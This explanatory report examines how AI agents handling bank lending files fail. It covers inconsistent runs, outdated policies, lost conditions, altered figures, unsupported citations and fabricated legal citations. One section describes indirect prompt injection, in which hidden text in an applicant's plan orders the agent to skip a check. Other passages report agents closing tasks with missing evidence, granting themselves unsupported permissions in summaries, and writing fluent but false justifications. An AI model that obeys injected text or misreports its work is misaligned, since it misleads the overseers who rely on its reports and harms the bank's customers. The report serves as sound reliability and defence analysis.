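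In a separate step, the model first decided which records applied. When the system used this step only for cases the model had flagged, the wrong citations disappeared. When it used the step for every case, two of the 15 runs still cited an irrelevant exception. Model calls rose from 15 to 21 when the step was used for flagged cases and to 26 when it was used for every case, not counting the calls that planned the searches.

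This test is very small. One person wrote the scenarios, the records and the expected answers, and running each scenario three times did not add new scenarios. The six errors are two distinct errors that the model repeated. The test shows that unsound citations can occur alongside a perfect record of actions, but it does not measure how often this happens in a company.

Salas found a related problem with claims of completion. In an invented task for approving a new supplier, the model reviewed its own plan and got it right, but it closed the task in all three runs even though one agreement lacked the required evidence. The model evidently reviewed the plan without checking that someone had carried it out.

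### The arithmetic of repeated runs

Developers commonly report pass@1, the chance that an agent succeeds on a single attempt. Over k attempts at the same task, pass@k is the chance that at least one succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do.

For an agent with a 90% chance of success on each attempt, pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds, is practically 100%. Pass^8, the chance that all eight succeed, is 0.9^8, or about 43%. In Anthropic's example, an agent with a 75% success rate has a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row. Pass@k suits a programmer who can test several drafts and keep the one that works. A bank cannot make eight decisions on a loan and keep the right one, because it has no separate way of knowing which one is right.

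The calculation for pass^k assumes that the runs are independent and have the same chance of success, as *Beyond pass@1* (2026) makes explicit. Real cases differ in difficulty, and *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) examines how such differences affect the conclusions people draw from an average. The same 90% average can come from very different agents:

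| Where the 90% average comes from | Chance of eight successes in a row on one randomly chosen case |
|---|---|
| Every case has a 90% chance of success. | 43% |
| Half the cases always succeed and half have an 80% chance. | 58% |
| Nine cases in ten always succeed and one in ten always fails. | 90% |

If the bank gives each of these agents eight different cases chosen at random, each has a 43% chance of getting all eight right. Repeatability determines whether the same applicant would get the same answer on another day and whether the bank can find the cases that go wrong, but it does not change how many errors the bank should expect.

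Predictable failures are easier to manage. If the failing tenth consists of files with two versions of a policy, the bank can send those files to a person and use the agent for the rest. But sorting won't help if every file has the same one-in-ten chance of failure. The bank would have to run each of the 200 old files several times, rather than once, to tell these two cases apart.

High repeatability does not show that an agent is accurate, because an agent that is always wrong is also perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues score consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, one that succeeds 90% of the time scores 0.64, and one that either always succeeds or always fails scores 1.

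Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each task in two tests, one of general assistance and one of airline customer service. Consistency of outcomes was low throughout, and overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, much less than accuracy. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways of solving a task. The newest models they tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are no longer the latest.

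A bank cannot eliminate this variation by setting the model's temperature to zero. Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each word, and at zero the model should always choose the most likely one. But the provider's computers process requests in different groupings, which causes small rounding differences that can change a word, and one changed word can lead to a different search. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on a programming test and found that the score from a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Some of the variation remained at a temperature of zero. If one lending agent beats another by two points on a single pass through the bank's old files, the difference may be noise.

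### The same decision by different routes

An agent's decisions can also be more or less repeatable than the steps it takes to reach them. *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) measured both on 100 invented financial cases. Half were alerts about transactions, which the agent could dismiss, investigate or escalate. The other half were errors in financial data, which it could fix, escalate or quarantine.

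GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 each ran every case three times. For each case, Khatchadourian took the share of runs that gave the most common decision, and separately the share that followed the most common sequence of steps. Three runs with the same decision and three different sequences would score 100% for the decision and 33% for the steps. After excluding cases with incomplete records, 570 of the 600 runs remained:

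| What had to match | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| Names and order of the tools | 69.4% | 66.9% |
| Tools, inputs and results | 51.5% | 45.0% |

The lowest figures overstate the problem somewhat, because different wording in a free-text field counts as a different step. Other differences changed the evidence the model found. In one data case, Claude Sonnet 5 used the same four tools in the same order on all three runs and escalated each time. On one run, its search for earlier cases returned nothing. On the other two, a slightly different search returned a record of 50 similar cases that had ended in escalation. If the bank's procedure required that history, only two of the three identical decisions would be supported.

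An agent can take different routes to a decision as long as each one establishes the required facts. It might read the manufacturer's accounts before the lending policy in one run and after it in another, and both decisions could be fully supported. SafeActBench therefore checks the facts instead of comparing the run with a reference sequence of steps. Variation in the steps is a reason to review a case, but it is not evidence of an error.

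Stable decisions can also need checking. In older records that Khatchadourian analysed, for 49 of the 50 data errors Claude Sonnet 4 usually chose quarantine, although the reference labels were much more varied. An agent that gives nearly every case the same answer is repeatable almost by definition. In another exercise, the small model Granite 4.1 3B had to escalate any discrepancy of $10 or more. Given a $20 discrepancy, it instead chose "investigate" on all three runs, with identical steps.

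A measure of agreement also depends on complete records. Khatchadourian took the logs of 48 runs in which the steps had repeated perfectly and deleted the first tool call from each. Agreement remained at 100%, even after he deleted every call, because the logs were all wrong in the same way. Comparing the logs with a separate record of completed tool calls exposed all the deletions.

### Checking the evidence before a banking action

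One remedy for agents that often act without enough evidence is to have a second model check the evidence before each action. Khatchadourian tried this in a simulated bank with 698 documents, where agents handled customers' requests. He ran each of 90 tasks three times under three arrangements.

In all three arrangements, ordinary code checked that a proposed change to the bank's records was properly formed. The first had no other check. The second added a general language model as a judge, and the third instead added a specialised model that chooses from a fixed list of answers. Both judges had to block an action if the evidence showed it was forbidden, send it for review if a required fact was missing, and otherwise allow it. Unlike these judges, a gate applies a fixed rule in ordinary code.

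Of the 270 runs in each arrangement, at least 121 completed the task with no judge, 81 with the general model as judge and 70 with the specialised one. A few outcomes were unknown, but too few to change the order. The benchmark did not measure whether the judged agents made fewer unjustified changes, so their lower completion rates don't mean that checking evidence is counterproductive. In each judged arrangement, more than a quarter of the proposed actions never reached the judge because the accompanying material exceeded a size limit, and the system treated these actions as needing review. The agent got two more attempts after a refusal, and a third refusal ended the run. With the general model as judge, 71 runs ended this way, and in 67 of them every refusal was due to the size limit.

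Khatchadourian therefore tested the judges separately on 108 constructed situations for which a written rule gave the right verdict. A third of the proposed actions were permitted, a third were forbidden, and a third lacked a required fact. Each judge saw every situation three times:

| | General model | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between repeated verdicts | 93.1% | 98.7% |
| Verdicts that matched the rule | 82.6% | 54.5% |
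| Situations with the wrong verdict all three times | 9 | 46 |
| Allowed although a required fact was missing | 6 of 107 | 36 of 108 |
| Blocked although permitted | 0 of 106 | 40 of 107 |

The specialised model was a more repeatable judge than the general model but much less accurate. A bank that chose between them on consistency would pick the wrong one. It could make the same mistake by looking only at forbidden actions, because the specialised model allowed none of them and the general model allowed two.

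The missing fact was sometimes today's date. One bank policy offered a reward for referring new customers until a certain day, and a judge cannot determine whether the offer is still open without the current date. In a follow-up based on one such task, the specialised model allowed all 40 requests that had no date. The general model allowed 20, sent three for review and gave no usable answer for the other 17. A lending agent would have the same problem if the manufacturer's two policies had effective dates and the context did not include the current date.

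Even when the date was given and the offer had expired, the specialised model allowed 18 of 20 requests that included the agent's written reasoning, but only one of 20 without it. The shorter input may explain part of the difference, and both sets of requests came from a single task.

All of Khatchadourian's cases are synthetic, and no independent banking experts checked the reference answers. He also could not run the statistical tests he had planned for the three arrangements, because outcomes were missing. His results are better evidence that agreement, accuracy and support can diverge than of how far they diverge at a real bank.

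### The case for judging outcomes alone

The head of a lending department might reply that only outcomes matter, because customers want the right decision and shareholders want sound loans. If an agent refers the right cases to senior officers 99.9% of the time, rejecting it for opening the wrong documents seems pointless. Experienced officers also rely on habits they cannot fully justify. And checking whether each decision is supported costs money, because it takes more lookups and model calls.

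The trouble is that accuracy on old cases does not reveal which habit produced it. Suppose the agent refers every loan that brings a borrower's debt above $5 million and leaves the rest to junior officers:

| Borrower | Debt | Earnings | Ratio | Current policy | The agent's habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | $6.4 million | $2.0 million | 3.2 | Senior | Senior |
| Large retailer | $6.4 million | $4.0 million | 1.6 | Junior | Senior |
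| Small workshop | $1.4 million | $0.4 million | 3.5 | Senior | Junior |

The habit works for the manufacturer, but it wastes a senior officer's time on the retailer and, in the workshop's case, breaks the bank's rules. If most of the bank's old files are for borrowers like the manufacturer, the agent will score very well.

The bank could expose this habit by testing the agent's outcomes on more small workshops, but it cannot test the agent on policies it has not written yet. If the bank lowers the limit to 2.5 next year, an agent that reads the current policy can apply the new limit at once, while one that relies on its habit will carry on as before, and the bank will learn of the problem only when someone reviews the errors.

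The bank also cannot measure the agent's accuracy during live work, because there is no reference answer and a bad loan may take years to fail. Before a decision takes effect, however, software can check whether the agent has opened the current policy. This matters for refusals because if the agent correctly refuses an applicant from habit rather than from the policy, the bank has no acceptable reason to give the applicant.

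The objection is stronger when work is easy to check and correct. If an agent sorts incoming post and staff return the occasional misplaced letter the same day, counting errors is probably enough. Human involvement also matters. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, but is unacceptable if it works unattended.

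Requiring decisions to be supported creates another problem, because someone has to write the list of required facts and may get it wrong. Salas wrote a rule for deciding whether a set of documents was complete and applied it to 30 new sets, which AI reviewers had assessed without seeing the rule. The rule rejected all 23 incomplete sets, but it also rejected all seven complete ones. A bank with a list like that would be judging its agents by a faulty standard. Outcomes are a useful check on the list, because a list that keeps rejecting sound decisions is probably wrong.

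The bank could measure all three properties by running the agent five times on each of its 200 old files and recording the decision, the documents the agent opened before deciding, and the values it took from them. If the agent referred the manufacturer in all five runs but opened the current policy before deciding in only two, its decisions on that file would be 100% accurate, 100% repeatable and at most 40% supported.

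## How errors enter when agents work from corporate documents

Before an agent can decide who may approve the manufacturer's loan, the right documents must be in the file and the search must return them. The model must then settle any disagreement between them, and their contents must survive summarising and editing. Each step has its own fault:

| Step | Fault | Example from the loan file |
|---|---|---|
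| Collecting the file | A needed document is absent | Nobody has uploaded the current lending policy |
| Searching | The search returns the wrong version | The agent receives only the old policy, with its limit of 3.5 |
| Comparing sources | Two sources conflict | The accounts put earnings at $2.0 million and the application at $2.2 million |
| Summarising | A condition disappears | An exception for fully secured loans becomes an exception for all loans |
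| Editing | A figure changes | A debt of $1.4 million becomes $0.4 million when the agent reformats the debt schedule |

Any of these faults could lead a junior officer to the same mistaken approval, so the bank cannot tell from the approval alone which one occurred.

### Absent documents

An agent that lacks a required fact can make a mistake even if everything it has read is true. *EpiSEM-Bench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 300 pairs of tasks. In one pair, a user asks the agent to pay a bill of $42,800. The approver's limit for a single payment is $30,000 in one version and $50,000 in the other, so the agent has to find the limit to know whether it may pay.

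The researchers then removed facts such as the limit from every ordinary tool response and left the rest unchanged. In some runs, they also provided an audit tool that returned the missing facts if the agent asked for them. These are the results for three of the ten models:

| | GPT-6 Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the permitted task with all facts available | 51.0% | 66.3% | 92.0% |
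| Took the forbidden action with all facts available | 3.0% | 4.0% | 77.3% |
| Took it in at least one run with facts missing | 21.0% | 45.7% | 97.3% |
| Took it in at least one such run despite having the audit tool | 3.0% | 9.3% | 94.0% |

The runs with missing facts gave each agent several chances to fail on the same task, which explains part of the increase. GPT-6 Luna's average failure rate across the omissions was only 7.9%. Its rates were also low partly because it often did not act, completing only about half the permitted tasks. It is a small, fast model, and larger models in its family may behave differently. Qwen3 14B often acted before using the audit tool, so providing the tool made little difference.

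A document can also be missing because the agent lacks permission to open it. *Partial Evidence Bench* (2026) distinguishes partial answers that state what is missing from those that appear complete. A credit memo based only on the accounts could still help an officer if it stated that the agent could not open the folder of existing loan agreements.

*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) proposes that software label each required fact as found, searched for without a match, out of date, or unknown because the lookup failed. If the bank's debt database is down and the agent writes "no other debts", it reports a failed lookup as a fact. Even a successful search with no match proves little unless the database covers every lender the manufacturer might have used.

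### How a search returns the old policy

Suppose the old policy contains the sentence "Credit above a ratio of 3.5 requires review by a senior officer", and the current policy has the same sentence with 3.0 instead of 3.5. The agent searches for "When must a senior officer review a loan?"

The search software commonly ranks passages by cosine similarity. For the query's vector q and a passage's vector d, this is q·d / (|q||d|), which is close to 1 when the vectors point in nearly the same direction. The two passages differ by one number, and the query contains no number, so their scores might be 0.84 and 0.83. The calculation does not favour the policy in force. If the old policy ranks first and the harness passes on only the top result, the model never receives the limit of 3.0.

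*StaleBench* (2026), a test of outdated entries in agents' memories, found that similarity search ranked the current version first 46% of the time, close to the result of picking a stored version at random. Naming the version in the query may not help much. In *VersionRAG* (Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues, 2025), ordinary search for a question about version 2.0 of a software library ranked that version's page last of seven. On 547 questions about amended UK statutes, including some about the changes themselves, ordinary search led to correct answers only 21% to 26% of the time, depending on the model.

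A bank cannot reliably solve this by having software overwrite any stored passage that closely resembles a new one. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) found that text with a changed value is, on average, closer to the original than a rephrasing of the same fact is, so a similarity threshold cannot separate an amendment from a duplicate. In one *StaleBench* trial of overwriting, 73 of 995 updates replaced a different fact, and 26 facts disappeared from the store.

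Returning only the outdated document appears to be more dangerous than returning it with the current one. In *The Delegation Danger Band* (2026), every model tended to follow an outdated note when the current one was absent, but stronger models resisted it when they had both. In *Governance-State Corruption in Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents* (2026), which tested models from six providers, outdated entries lowered scores by 31 to 63 percentage points more than conflicting ones did, although the automated scoring lacked independent validation. A likely reason is that a single outdated entry looks normal, with no conflicting entry to reveal the problem.

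An agent can apply the wrong rule if it relies on the newest document. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) distinguishes the date a system records a rule from the date the rule takes effect. If a bank uploads a policy in May that takes effect in July, a loan decided in June still falls under the earlier policy. To choose the right policy, the agent needs each policy's effective date and the date of the decision.

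### Conflicts that the model notices

Two sources can also conflict when neither has replaced the other. *Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution* gives the example of a procedure that accepts price differences below €250 on invoices from preferred suppliers, and a policy that sends every difference involving medical equipment to compliance staff. A €100 difference on a preferred supplier's invoice for a hospital bed falls under both. The agent needs to know which rule takes precedence, and it can't determine that from the documents' dates.

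*Detecting Is Not Resolving* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that detect conflicting evidence also handle it safely. The study used six scripted conversations about health, technical safety, finance and the environment. Each had four turns: a general question, a follow-up, a request to reconcile the evidence, and a request for a recommendation. At every turn, the software retrieved five documents and kept them in the context. The researchers planted misleading material in 30% of the collection and varied the turns at which it could appear.

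The main experiment used four small open models. An automated judge rated the danger of each answer, and a keyword search identified answers that acknowledged a conflict:

| Model | Acknowledged the conflict | Dangerous final recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 44% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51% | 67% |
| Llama 3 8B | 24% | 39% |
| Mistral 7B | 12% | 18% |

The judges often classed a safe discussion of a risk as dangerous, and they reported rates of dangerous recommendations roughly two to four times as high as human raters did. In the sample that people rated, Qwen2.5 7B gave dangerous recommendations 15% of the time. The main finding held up in the human ratings, where acknowledging the conflict changed the rate of dangerous recommendations by about two percentage points or less in each of the four models.

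In a typical failure, the model noted the conflicting evidence and then recommended the dangerous course anyway. When Qwen2.5 models acknowledged the conflict, people judged the recommendation dangerous in 33% of conversations with the smallest version and 91% with the largest, 32-billion-parameter version, though these percentages come from few cases. Telling Qwen2.5 7B that it could express uncertainty reduced the share of its recommendations that people judged dangerous from 15% to 8%, but no instruction worked for every model.

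These models are old, and the results don't show how often a current one would fail. With ordinary instructions, even GPT-4o, an earlier commercial model, almost never gave a dangerous recommendation in the same test. The finding is still useful for reviewing an agent's work. An agent might note in a credit memo that the file contains two limits, then recommend junior approval under the higher one. The reviewing officer should check which limit the agent applied and why, because noting the conflict is weak evidence that the agent resolved it.

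### Conditions lost in summaries

Omissions are harder to detect than inventions in a summary. A reviewer can catch an invented guarantee by searching the source for it, but if the summary leaves out a condition, every sentence in it may still match the source.

*TriBench-Ko* (2026), a test of models on judicial work, includes a summary that correctly reports a court's decision that a contract was void. The summary omits the lower court's reasoning, the higher court's rebuttal, and the point that the plaintiff's filing was still procedurally valid. Qwen3.5 9B accepted the summary, but the omitted points were legally essential according to the expert annotation.

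Automated checks may even ignore omissions by design. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reproduces the instructions for a model that checks AI-written clinical notes against transcripts. Under these instructions, information missing from the note is not an error, and the model must not flag it. This makes some sense for a short note, which must leave out most of the conversation. But under the same instruction, a model checking a summary of the loan file would not flag the omission of "if the loan is fully secured".

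The harness can also introduce this fault when it condenses a long context, even if nobody asked for a summary. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) examined summaries agents wrote for their own later use. Unsupported permissions appeared in at least 0.1% of the summaries by Qwen3 8B and 1.3% of those by gpt-oss-20b. In most of the examples found during development, the summary extended an approval to delete one record to cover others, or described a pending request as approved. At the higher rate, an agent that condensed 10,000 files once each would produce about 130 summaries with unsupported permissions.

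### Figures altered during editing

Agents also change documents, and the next agent may treat the changed version as a source. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Microsoft researchers Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured the damage over long sequences of edits. They tested 19 models on real documents from 52 professional fields, including accounting, programming and music notation.

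The experiment needed no reference answers because a second instruction could reverse each edit. For example, a model had to split an organisation's accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then, in a new session, merge them back into one file in date order. A perfect model would recover the original ledger. Each sequence contained ten round trips, or 20 interactions.

After each round trip, a program written for that type of document parsed the original and the result into their parts and compared them. Ingredients counted for 40% of a recipe's score, steps for 40% and tips for 20%. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 grams would lower the score, but rewriting 200 grams as 0.2 kilograms would not.

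| Model | Score after 2 interactions | Score after 20 interactions | Runs with at least one severe error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 73.1 | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 55.2% |

The study's headline figure, an average loss of about 25%, comes from the final scores of these three models. Most of the loss came from severe errors, which the researchers defined as a drop of at least ten points in one round trip. The damage was therefore uneven across documents, and a bank that inspected a few good results could easily miss the problem. In the leading models, incorrect content caused more of the loss than missing content, and it is also harder to spot.

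Four GPT models scored six points lower on average when they had tools for reading and writing files and running code. Removing irrelevant documents raised GPT-5.4's final score only from 71.5 to 77.8. Python code was a clear exception, and 17 of the 19 models preserved it almost perfectly.

Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the test as a stress test with limited human checking. The researchers used a simple harness, did not measure whether users' tasks succeeded, and expect checks in commercial products to reduce the damage. All three leading models now have successors, and a credit file would rarely go through 20 complete restructurings.

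A single error can still make a loan appear to be within a junior officer's authority. If the agent changes $1.4 million to $0.4 million while reformatting the manufacturer's debt schedule, the calculated total debt falls to $5.4 million and the ratio to 2.7. The bank can prevent this by keeping the original schedule read-only and having ordinary code compare the totals after every edit.

### Instructions inside documents

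Everything in the context reaches the model as text, so the bank's instructions and a sentence in the applicant's business plan arrive in much the same form. If the plan contains an order to skip the ratio check, perhaps in white type that no officer would notice, the model may obey it as if it came from the bank. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. The bank therefore has to treat text in a document as data for the agent to check, and accept instructions only from sources it has chosen beforehand. Wording alone can't distinguish data from instructions, because a genuine lending policy is also full of orders. The policy has authority because the bank issued it and it is in force. Labelling outside documents as untrusted may help, but a model can still follow instructions in them, so nothing in an applicant's file should be able to grant a permission or trigger a consequential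 action by itself.

### Completed reviews with unmet requirements

Real document work combines these steps, and the agent often has to find what is wrong before it can fix it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *FilingLoop*, using letters from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share sales. When a company prepares to sell shares to the public, SEC staff comment on gaps in its draft filing, and the company's lawyers reply and revise it. They reconstructed 380 rounds of review from 96 companies, nearly all of them about new share offerings. The researchers divided 3,012 SEC comments into 6,099 requirements, such as adding a figure to the filing or explaining a choice to the staff.

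In each task, one agent reviews the draft without seeing the SEC's comments on it. It might notice that a company attributes 40% revenue growth to strong demand without explaining what drove that demand. A second agent answers the reviewer's concerns, requests missing facts from a separate service and edits the filing. The two agents have up to three exchanges.

GPT-6.1 Sol then scores the final documents in three stages. It matches the agent's concerns with the SEC's comments, checks whether the documents meet each requirement, and looks for unsupported claims and harmful changes. A promise to amend the filing earns nothing if the filing stays the same. The researchers tested eight combinations of model and agent software:

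| Measure | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 99.21% | 100% |
| Individual requirements met | 19.56% | 27.96% |
| SEC comments fully resolved | 12.55% | 20.75% |
| Tasks with every requirement met | 3.42% | 5.26% |

"Completed" means that the agents and the scoring ran to the end. An agent that overlooks a problem has less work to finish, so completion may partly reflect what the agent missed. In the system that met the most requirements, 87.6% of the unmet ones belonged to comments that the reviewing agent had never matched.

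Agents also left out facts they already had. In the case of the company Evolus, the service gave the agent the reasons for keeping exact royalty rates confidential. The agent corrected the payment figures but omitted those reasons from its reply, and it met three of the five requirements. Harmful changes were less common, with the researchers' own two systems making at least one harmful change in 4.5% and 5.8% of the tasks checked for such changes.

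The 5.26% figure is a harsh measure. The average task has 16 requirements, so an agent with an independent 95% chance of meeting each one would fully resolve it only 44% of the time. These measures also give no credit for valid concerns that the SEC did not raise. The grading model also powered the system that did best on individual requirements, and the researchers did not measure its agreement with human graders. Even so, a 28% success rate on single requirements is far below a 99% completion rate. A bank that tracked only how many credit memos its agent finished would learn almost nothing about whether the memos covered the manufacturer's risks.

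### Better document management as the remedy

A records manager might argue that most of these errors come from poor record-keeping, and that there would be less reason to restrict the agent if the bank withdrew old policies, gave each rule an owner and recorded its dates. *Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution* proposes a shared store of this kind. It splits documents into single rules and records each rule's source, when it applies, the required action and the reason. When a limit changes, staff update it in one place for all agents.

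The evidence for this is strong when the error comes from using the wrong version of a document. Stuhlmann and colleagues labelled each passage with its document and version, and searched only the version the question was about. With one model, accuracy on questions about software documents was 85.5%, compared with 40.5% for ordinary search. The bank would need to label its old policies rather than delete them, since it may later have to explain decisions made under them.

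Labels have to be complete, though, and someone has to recognise that two files are versions of the same document. *GVD* (2026) points out that a new version of a guideline may add, remove and rephrase so many rules that this is not obvious. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested the effect of gaps in a record of replaced documents. They asked models to check answers that cited outdated internet standards. With a correct record, the models caught nearly every outdated citation, as a simple lookup would. The researchers then removed 24 replacements from the record, so that it listed the old documents as still in force:

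| Model | Caught from the texts alone | Caught with the faulty record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

Warning the models that the record was incomplete led all but Gemma to catch most of the errors they had stopped catching, but it also brought back false alarms. A mostly accurate policy register could therefore make an agent worse at noticing the policies that the register records incorrectly.

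Better retrieval also does not guarantee better decisions. In *StaleBench*, sorting results by date increased by 46 percentage points the share of searches that ranked the current version first, yet one of the two models that used the results did worse on the final task. In the payment-limit test by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, agents took forbidden actions in 3.0% to 77.3% of tasks even when every necessary fact was available. The bank can tidy its own lending policies, but it can't control what applicants send, which will still include inconsistent accounts and long email threads.

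The bank should probably start with its policies and approval limits, because there are few of them and each affects many loans. This would also make outside controls more reliable, since a gate that reads 3.5 from an outdated register will enforce the wrong limit every time. But the store proposed in *Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution* informs agents without formally constraining them, so an agent that has read the correct limit of 3.0 could still record a junior approval at 3.2.

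## How fluent writing hides weak evidence

Suppose the agent's credit memo on the manufacturer contains this sentence: "At 3.2 times earnings, the proposed debt is within policy (Lending Policy, page 14)." The ratio is correct, but page 14, which sets the limit at 3.5, comes from a superseded policy. The current policy requires a senior officer to review the loan.

The sentence reads well, sounds certain and has a source, yet the decision it recommends lacks evidential support:

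| Property | Meaning | In the memo |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | The text is grammatical, well organised and easy to read | Present |
| Stated confidence | How certain the text sounds, in words or as a percentage | Present, since "is within policy" has no qualification |
| Citation | A pointer to a source | Present, and the page is real |
| Evidential support | The agent established every required fact, for the right case, before the decision | Absent, because the agent never established the limit in force |

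A model can produce the first three without the fourth because those three are features of text. Models learn to predict likely text, and "within policy (page 14)" is a likely phrase in a credit memo whether or not it is true. Support depends on what the documents contain and which are in force. *From Documents to Decisions* (Wang, Cheng and Chang, 2026), a review of company systems, notes that even when a system cites retrieved documents, its conclusions may not fully match them.

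The memo would even pass a check that the cited page agrees with the sentence, because that check doesn't cover whether the policy is in force. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) makes a similar point about legal claims with real citations.

### Plausible text in place of missing evidence

Models learn to write coherent prose and tend to fill gaps in the evidence instead of pointing them out, according to *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)* (Ahuja, 2026). In one of the paper's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to extract the terms of a $3 billion bond issue by the hospital company HCA from a shortened prospectus. The shortened text omitted the price at which HCA must buy back the bonds after a change of control. The model noted the omission but added that the price is "typically 101%". That figure may well be right, but it came from outside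 the document. Without the word "typically", a reader could not have distinguished it from the extracted terms.

Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested what agents do when evidence is hard to find. Six models answered 41 questions about invented finance and insurance documents, three times each. In one condition, the folder held only the documents needed for the answer. In the other, it also held many irrelevant ones. Some agents used up their search budget and then had to answer, while others stopped searching by themselves:

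| Model | Correct, needed documents only | Correct, full folder | Wrong after stopping by itself, needed documents only | Wrong after stopping by itself, full folder | Ran out of searches, full folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.9% | 78.9% | 17.1% | 9.8% | 20% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 89.4% | 77.9% | 10.6% | 5.7% | 55% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 87.0% | 74.0% | 13.0% | 26.0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2% | 67.5% | 14.8% | 32.5% | 0% |

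With the full folder, Gemini and Qwen never used up their search budget, and they gave about twice as many unforced wrong answers as before. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 often searched until the budget ran out. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 87.8% of the time when it chose to stop, but only 44.0% of the time when it had to answer because the budget had run out. A record of why the search ended could therefore help a bank judge how reliable an answer is, but the finished memo would not normally include this.

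A wrong answer in this test does not prove that the agent filled a gap, because it may have found the right passage and misread it. Sánchez also found that several conclusions depended on the grading program. The study also documents one incident from real use in which Fable 5 combined accurate tables of numbers with invented explanations. One incident does not show how often this happens, but an officer who recalculates the 3.2 and finds it correct may be more inclined to trust the sentence about the policy.

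### Citations that do not support the claim

To measure citation support, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models research questions on the web and write reports with links. Software extracted each claim with its link and fetched the page. It then tested whether the link worked, and a language model judged whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the claim. These are four of the results:

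| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who clicks a few links and sees pages on the right subject will therefore overestimate how well the report is supported. When Onweller and colleagues let models do more research, raising the maximum number of tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. The shares of working links and relevant pages stayed above 92%.

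These support figures are probably low, because the judge failed a claim whenever the judge was uncertain, and the software applied a link at the end of a passage to all the unlinked sentences before it. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites another benchmark in which 78% to 94% of citations supported their claims. The support rate clearly varies with the product and the scoring method. The gap between how often a cited page is relevant and how often it supports the claim is more useful to a bank, because a quick check detects only relevance.

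Specialised legal products have had the same weakness. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes an earlier preregistered study of commercial legal research tools, some of them marketed as hallucination-free. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, compared with at least 58% for general-purpose models.

Using a second model to check citations only partly solves the problem. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) took real citations from US court opinions and lawyers' briefs and altered some of them. Verma replaced the cited case with a different one in the easy version and changed only the page number in the hard version. Models then read each claim with the text of the cited case or page and judged whether the text supported the claim.

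The 14 model configurations caught 93% to 100% of the wrong cases, but only 37% to 61% of the wrong pages in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. On opinions, GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning caught 59.8% of the wrong pages and wrongly flagged 13.1% of the valid citations. In an opinion with 100 citations, ten of them to wrong pages, it would catch about six of the ten and wrongly flag about 12 valid citations.

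Verma examined the wrong pages that GPT-5 had accepted. In about two-thirds of them, the model justified its verdict with a fluent explanation that cited an express statement the page did not contain. Legal analysts agreed with the expected labels only 84% to 88% of the time, so some of the altered pages may have supported their claims by chance, and the true detection rates may be somewhat higher.

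### Wrong citations in court

Professional failures of this kind are best documented in courts, because opponents and judges can look up what a lawyer cites. In *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023, a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) found more than 1,000 filings with fabricated citations, and the number is rising every year.

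Verma recounts *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a 2025 case in which a California appeal court sanctioned a lawyer for citing fabricated authorities. The court refused to make the lawyer pay the other side, because the opposing lawyers had not alerted it to the fabrications and seemed to have noticed them only after the court did. Lawyers on both sides had apparently handled the brief without looking up its cases.

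A database lookup will show that a cited case does not exist, but it would not expose the false quotation in another filing that Verma reproduces. That filing correctly cited a real decision, *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, but attributed to it a quotation that appears nowhere in the decision. The quotation resembled legal principles associated with that litigation, so a lawyer who knew the field might have found it familiar. The loan memo is more like this filing than the one in *Mata*, because the memo's source is also real.

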